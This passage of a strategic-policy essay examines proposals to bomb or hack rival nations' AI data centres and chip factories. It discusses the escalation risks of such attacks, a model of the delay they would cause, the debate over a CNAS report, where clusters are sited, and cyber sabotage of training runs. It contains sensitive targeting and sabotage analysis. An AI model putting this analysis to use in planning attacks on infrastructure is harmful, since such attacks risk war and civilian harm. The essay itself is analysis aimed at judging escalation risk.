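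The purpose of the attack, to stop a rival from growing stronger, would also be new. India called its 2019 raid preemptive because it said Jaish-e-Mohammed was planning more bombings, but it was not trying to weaken Pakistan itself. The closest precedent is the attack on China's nuclear sites that the Soviet Union raised in soundings in 1969 but never carried out. The purpose of an attack affects how the victim expects the fighting to end. A rival hit in retaliation for a bombing can guess that the attacker will stop once it feels it has retaliated enough, but a government that bombs a cluster to keep its rival behind has a reason to bomb the next one too.

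Pakistan could fill in the craters at Sargodha without giving India a reason to strike again. But if China started rebuilding a cluster, both China and the United States would know that this recreated the danger that had led to the American attack, which could lead to another strike.

A single small strike would therefore resemble past strikes in location, and might kill no more people than the raids of May 2025. But it would hit a new kind of target for a new purpose, and target and purpose most affect how much more the victim expects to lose.

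### What five limited clashes can tell us

A victim would not necessarily go to war over an attack that has no precedent. As of 2018, no nuclear-armed state had ever deliberately bombed another's undisputed territory, and as of April 2025, none had deliberately bombed another's main air bases. India has since done both, six years apart, and no major war followed either time.

However, the same history does not show where the limit is. Suppose the five clashes on the Ussuri, at Kargil, at Balakot, at Galwan and in May 2025 each had the same independent chance of growing into a major war. If that chance was 10%, all five would stay limited 59% of the time. If it was 45%, all five would still stay limited just over 5% of the time, so the conventional 5% cut-off would not quite rule it out. The record is therefore consistent with these clashes having been fairly safe or extremely dangerous.

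Even that calculation only applies to another clash of the same kind. Governments also presumably avoided the attacks that frightened them most, so the ones they made may have been safer than average. Someone who has walked onto a frozen lake five times, a little further each time, has learned that the ice held in those places, but not where it would break, because it hasn't broken yet.

There may be no single fixed limit. The same strike might start a war during a crisis over Taiwan but not in a quiet year under a cautious leader.

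### How much delay bombing would buy

A government would weigh this risk against the possible gain. A 2026 model of strikes on computing capacity estimates how long an attack would delay a country's progress towards superintelligence.

The model starts with the "effective compute" that a developer needs to train AI of a given level. This measure combines the number and speed of the chips with the quality of the algorithms. If researchers find a method that needs half as much computation for the same result, effective compute doubles with the same chips.

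The next input is a forecast of the world's supply of AI chips, divided between countries and sites using data on known clusters. China's share starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the date of the attack, assuming that American restrictions on importing, smuggling and renting chips partly work. A separate estimate of software progress links the two halves of the model, because researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and so improve their algorithms more slowly. The modeller then removes some of the chips, runs the forecast again and compares the dates.

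| Attack | What the attacker destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest data centres only | 50% to 90% of existing computing power | Very little delay |
| Chip supply only | Factories of the main Taiwanese and Chinese chipmakers, TSMC and SMIC | Nearly ten times the peak delay, but only if the attack comes early |
| Both together | The data centres and the factories | A similar peak, but the attack stays useful for longer |
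| Continued attacks | The factories, 90% of computing power at the start, then 90% of new capacity every month | The longest delay |

The delays range from roughly one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence, when a rival would be most frightened, would gain no more than three years in any version. By a conservative count, the attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, many with more than one building.

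Destroying 90% of a country's AI chips would achieve little, because most of the chips it will ever use do not exist yet. Imagine a country with 100 units of computing power that plans to have 300 a year later and 900 the year after. An attack leaves it with 10. If it keeps to its building plans, it adds 200 units in the first year and 600 in the second, which takes it to 210 and then 810. Its shortfall against the plan falls from 90% just after the attack to 30% after one year and 10% after two.

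The victim's government can also pool the surviving chips. In the model, it can take nine-tenths of them, and nine-tenths of all new chips, and give them to the leading company to use only for AI research. As an invented example, suppose that company owned 20 of the country's 100 units of computing power, and used 12 for research and the rest to serve customers. If an attack destroys 60 units, the company receives 36 of the remaining 40, three times what it used for research before the attack. If the attack destroys 90, it receives 9, a quarter less than it used for research before. In the model itself, pooling nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack on data centres and factories, and after some attacks on chip supply alone, the leading project ends up ahead of where it would have been without the attack.

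In practice, pooling would work somewhat less well. The surviving chips would be older on average and spread over many smaller sites, which would make it harder to train one large model on them. The government would also have to take computing power from banks, hospitals and ordinary businesses.

Other assumptions also shorten the estimated delay. The model assumes that the victim keeps building at the planned rate, but private investors might not want to pay for another campus after the last one was bombed. If the government did not replace their money, the delay would be longer. The model also assumes that AI will increasingly speed up its own development, which helps the victim catch up. Because the estimate depends on so many forecasts, the exact number of years is not very reliable. The point about future chips is more reliable, because it holds whenever a country is adding computing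 power quickly and can keep doing so.

### The trouble with a small strike

An attacker that wanted its strike to resemble past clashes would hit a handful of sites on one night and then stop. This would hardly delay the victim, according to the model's figures. Even the owner of a campus as large as New Carlisle could move urgent work elsewhere.

To cause years of delay, an attacker would have to bomb dozens of sites, possibly including factories in Taiwan, and then keep bombing whatever the victim built. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a war like that, and few people would call it limited. A strike small enough that it might be safe would therefore achieve little, and the precedents give no reason to think a more effective campaign would be safe.

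This dilemma is worse for China than for the United States. China would have to destroy far more computing power and would have fewer ways to reach it. It also relies heavily on American-designed chips, many of them made in Taiwan, so attacking the factories there would damage its own supply. The United States would have fewer sites to strike, and China would find it harder to replace its chips, but American forces would still have to fight their way to several dozen targets in mainland China.

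A small strike could still serve as a warning, much as India presented its attack on Pakistan's air bases as a message. A strike could also be worthwhile if a rival had put its most important project in one building and was only weeks from finishing. But the attacker would need extraordinarily good intelligence to know that, and copies of the model might already be elsewhere. Attacking the chip factories early would cause the longest delay with the fewest targets. At that stage, though, a government would have little evidence that superintelligence was coming and would struggle to justify bombing Taiwan.

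### Norms, self-defence and bad intelligence

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few governments now regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation. They expect this to change as officials realise what it could do, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that once norms have shifted, a government could justify sabotage to people at home and abroad as self-defence against a bid for total power.

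Norms about targets shift. India bombed only its own side of the Line of Control in 1999 but bombed Pakistani air bases in 2025. Many Indians considered the 2025 strikes justified, but Pakistan did not accept them and attacked Indian bases the same night. Hendrycks and Khoja mostly explain how an attacker could defend its decision, which does not settle how the victim would respond. The change they predict could even make the response harsher, because a government that has come to see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival will probably see its own AI project as indispensable.

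Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, are more worried about escalation. They call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" in a critique quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, and warn that a state might attack too early because it had misjudged its rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that bad intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think agreed steps of escalation, inspections and regular talks would make a mistake less likely.

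The fear would exist anyway, but a government that had never prepared to bomb data centres would need longer to act on a false report, and someone might find the error in that time. The proposed inspections would help a great deal if both countries allowed them, though either country could want inspections without threatening to bomb.

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state would lose its AI project whether it gave the project up or had it bombed, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is still useful, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and might choose less alarming research methods. That is plausible, but it makes for a fairly weak deterrent. To deter a determined government, the threat must put more at risk than the project, most obviously by raising the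 chance of a wider war, which would endanger the attacker too.

Delaney estimates the probability of each of the three claims behind MAIM, for the case where the United States leads. Delaney puts the chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at about 70%. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it acts and delays American AI by at least six months, and if it acts, a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that sabotage of any kind would hold back American AI. The chance of a missile strike would be much lower. Delaney's list of possible actions runs from cyberattacks and hired criminals who cut cables, through killing researchers and firing conventional missiles, to nuclear explosions high above the United States to burn out its electronics. Delaney thinks China is much less likely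 to choose the later ones.

Delaney thinks China might hold back mainly for fear of American retaliation, especially if it attacked American soil. He thinks it might act mainly because no American promise about how to use superintelligence would bind a future government that had it. An attack on data centres would seem less outlandish, Delaney adds, if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. The attacks on Russian and Israeli refineries fit this, since both countries were already at war.

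Delaney's figures also imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China acts and the United States does not back down, which would be a worse outcome. Some of those cases would lead to a race in better-protected data centres and no war. Still, sabotage that makes the United States back down is only one and a half times as likely as sabotage that does not. All three inputs are one researcher's judgement, and lowering each by ten percentage points would cut the 25% to 15%.

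The last input is the hardest to judge from past clashes. India and Pakistan could both stop in 2025 because both could claim to have won. An American president would find it hard to claim victory just after losing a major cluster. Delaney suggests that Washington could instead say it was slowing AI development because of its own safety concerns. That could work after a quiet cyberattack, but hardly anyone would believe it if television were showing an AI campus on fire.

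### Stokes and his critics

Much of this debate treats China as the likely attacker because it has fewer chips. A CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, published on 27 August 2026, considers the reverse, in which China is about to get human-level AI first. In its summary, CNAS recommends a "scenario exercise" on when and how the United States might intervene against China's project, and does not mention bombing. It also recommends talks with China about AI and says human-level AI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance.

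The passages about strikes come from the body of the report, as journalists have quoted it. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that a country that had fallen behind could sabotage the front-runner's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". It also quotes the line "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." According to a French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes called military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war.

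At an online event on 3 September, Stokes reportedly said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action, which the report raised as an option. This account comes from Guancha, a Chinese news site that drew on the South China Morning Post. Guancha ran a headline saying the think tank proposed attacking Chinese data centres, which is stronger than anything Stokes is quoted as saying.

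There is a reasonable case for this kind of preparation. Armed forces plan for many wars they hope never to fight, and a president who had thought about the problem in advance might be less likely to order a strike in a panic. Better intelligence could also show that there was nothing to bomb. But Chinese officials cannot easily tell a study from a plan. In 1969, Soviet questions about an attack on China's nuclear sites helped prompt Chinese leaders to leave the capital. Guancha acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy, but said that discussing strikes so openly still poisons relations.

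William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, objected that a strike could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He also called it extremely reckless to bomb data centres over how China might or might not use them in future. Stokes appears to agree about the danger of war, so they mainly disagree about whether any forecast could be good enough to justify the risk. Hartung's position is easier to defend for now, because no government has a reliable way to tell when a rival is about to reach human-level AI. The kind of exercise Stokes wants might well come to the same conclusion.

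Hu Xijin, the former editor of China's nationalist *Global Times*, gave the angriest answer. He wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and respond by attacking American bases and American-owned data centres in the Asia-Pacific, then targets in the United States. He suggested putting conventional warheads on intercontinental missiles, which he thought China could easily afford at a few hundred million yuan each. He also wanted China to have, as soon as possible, more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use.

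Hu is retired and wrote as a private citizen, and he noted that neither government discusses such scenarios in public. His article is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese leaders would do. He also had an obvious motive to sound fierce, since he argued that Washington might attack if it thought China would not retaliate.

Hu's proposal shows how a reply that seems to match the original attack could widen the conflict. American companies' data centres in the Asia-Pacific are in places such as Japan, Singapore and Australia, so hitting them would mean attacking countries that had not bombed China. An intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead would look the same on American warning screens as one with a nuclear warhead. Hu's rule also has little to do with the value of computing power. He wrote that once the United States attacks the Chinese mainland, its own homeland becomes a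 target, which would apply equally if the Americans had bombed a warehouse. Moving the fighting to either homeland would cross a boundary that both countries can recognise, even if the target were worth little.

### Clusters far from cities and bases

Choosing where to build AI clusters can make an attack on them less dangerous. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Delaney recommends remote sites to people who want MAIM to work, and says the sites should be away from important military and civilian infrastructure.

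With fewer deaths, the attacker could more plausibly say that it had only wanted to stop the machines. If the cluster were far from any military base, an incoming missile would also be less likely to look like the start of an attack on the armed forces.

The United States has not followed this advice at its best-known AI site, in Abilene. The city is also home to Dyess Air Force Base, which operates B-1 bombers and is due to receive the B-21, a new bomber that can carry nuclear weapons. An officer tracking a missile towards Abilene could not be sure whether it was aimed at the AI site or the base. Building on empty land does not guarantee separation either, because armed forces also use such land. China has dug fields of missile silos in the deserts of Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, and it encourages companies to build data centres in Gansu and Inner Mongolia. These regions are so large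 that a cluster there could still be hundreds of kilometres from a silo, but planners would have to check.

Physical distance also does not isolate a cluster from the networks that depend on it. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the American foreign-policy institute FPRI, describes how a fault at one Amazon data centre in northern Virginia on 20 October 2025 disrupted banking, logistics and government work and caused more than 6.5 million website outages. The paper warns that the US military's command and control also suffers when computing slows down. A strike on a desert cluster that ran software for the Pentagon could therefore affect military operations far from the site. To get the full benefit of a remote site, the owner would have to keep military work and essential public services off it and convince the rival that it had done so.

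Vogt and Kollars expect the new megacampuses to change what armed forces plan to defend. Remote sites could invite attack, because a government that believes it can destroy one without killing many people has less reason to hold back. A site further inland may also force the attacker to break through more air defences.

Building clusters away from towns and bases still seems worthwhile, because it would limit the harm if deterrence failed. But a government that relied on their location to keep retaliation small would be assuming that the attacked state cared mainly about deaths.

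### Cyberattack instead of bombs

Hackers could attack a cluster from abroad by corrupting a training run, shutting down the cooling or damaging the power supply. Delaney notes that governments have come to treat cyberattacks, unlike missile strikes, as normal.

There is some experimental evidence that people judge cyberattacks and physical attacks differently. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to hypothetical attacks carried out by different means. People were less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought the damage was comparable. This fits Schelling's idea that a boundary between kinds of weapon can limit a conflict.

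A survey of the public is limited evidence of what a president would decide, however. The respondents knew the scenario was hypothetical, and they had no intelligence officers telling them that more attacks were coming. The experiment also did not address the loss of a lead in AI, which many members of the public would barely notice but some officials might regard as a catastrophe.

Actual cyberattacks between nuclear powers offer only modest reassurance. After the fighting at Galwan in 2020, the security company Recorded Future found signs that hackers linked to China had got into parts of India's electricity system. Some officials suspected that the hackers had caused a blackout in Mumbai that October, but India's power minister blamed human error. If the blackout was an attack, it was close to one on a strategic homeland asset. The case also shows that cyberattacks can be easier to absorb,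 because a government that does not want a fight can decline to name the attacker or to acknowledge that an attack took place.

The same secrecy limits what an attacker can gain. If the victim thinks its training run failed because of a software fault, it will fix the fault and carry on without taking the failure as a warning. But if the attacker takes credit, the victim comes under more pressure to respond. Many intrusions are also hard to repeat, since each one can reveal a weakness that the victim then repairs. After several attacks, a developer would probably disconnect its most important machines from outside networks and screen its staff more carefully.

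A cyberattack would also usually do less lasting damage than a bomb. A developer can often restart training from a saved copy, and a cooling failure may destroy few of the chips. Cyberattack therefore eases the dilemma of the small strike but doesn't remove it, since it probably carries less risk of war but, for some of the same reasons, probably delays the developer less.

Delaney suggests that those who favour MAIM should not want AI companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals who can still hack a project have less reason to bomb it. But spies and criminals could use the same security gaps to steal the model. An American company would have to leave its most valuable product partly exposed to make a Chinese missile attack less likely, and it is hard to imagine its shareholders or the US government agreeing.

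An attack without explosives could also provoke a severe response. Hendrycks and Khoja mention that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They use this to argue that a vague threat can deter, since nobody has taken down the American power grid. But if the threat is real, a hacker who burned out the transformers of a large AI campus and accidentally blacked out a city could cause much the same crisis as a bomb.
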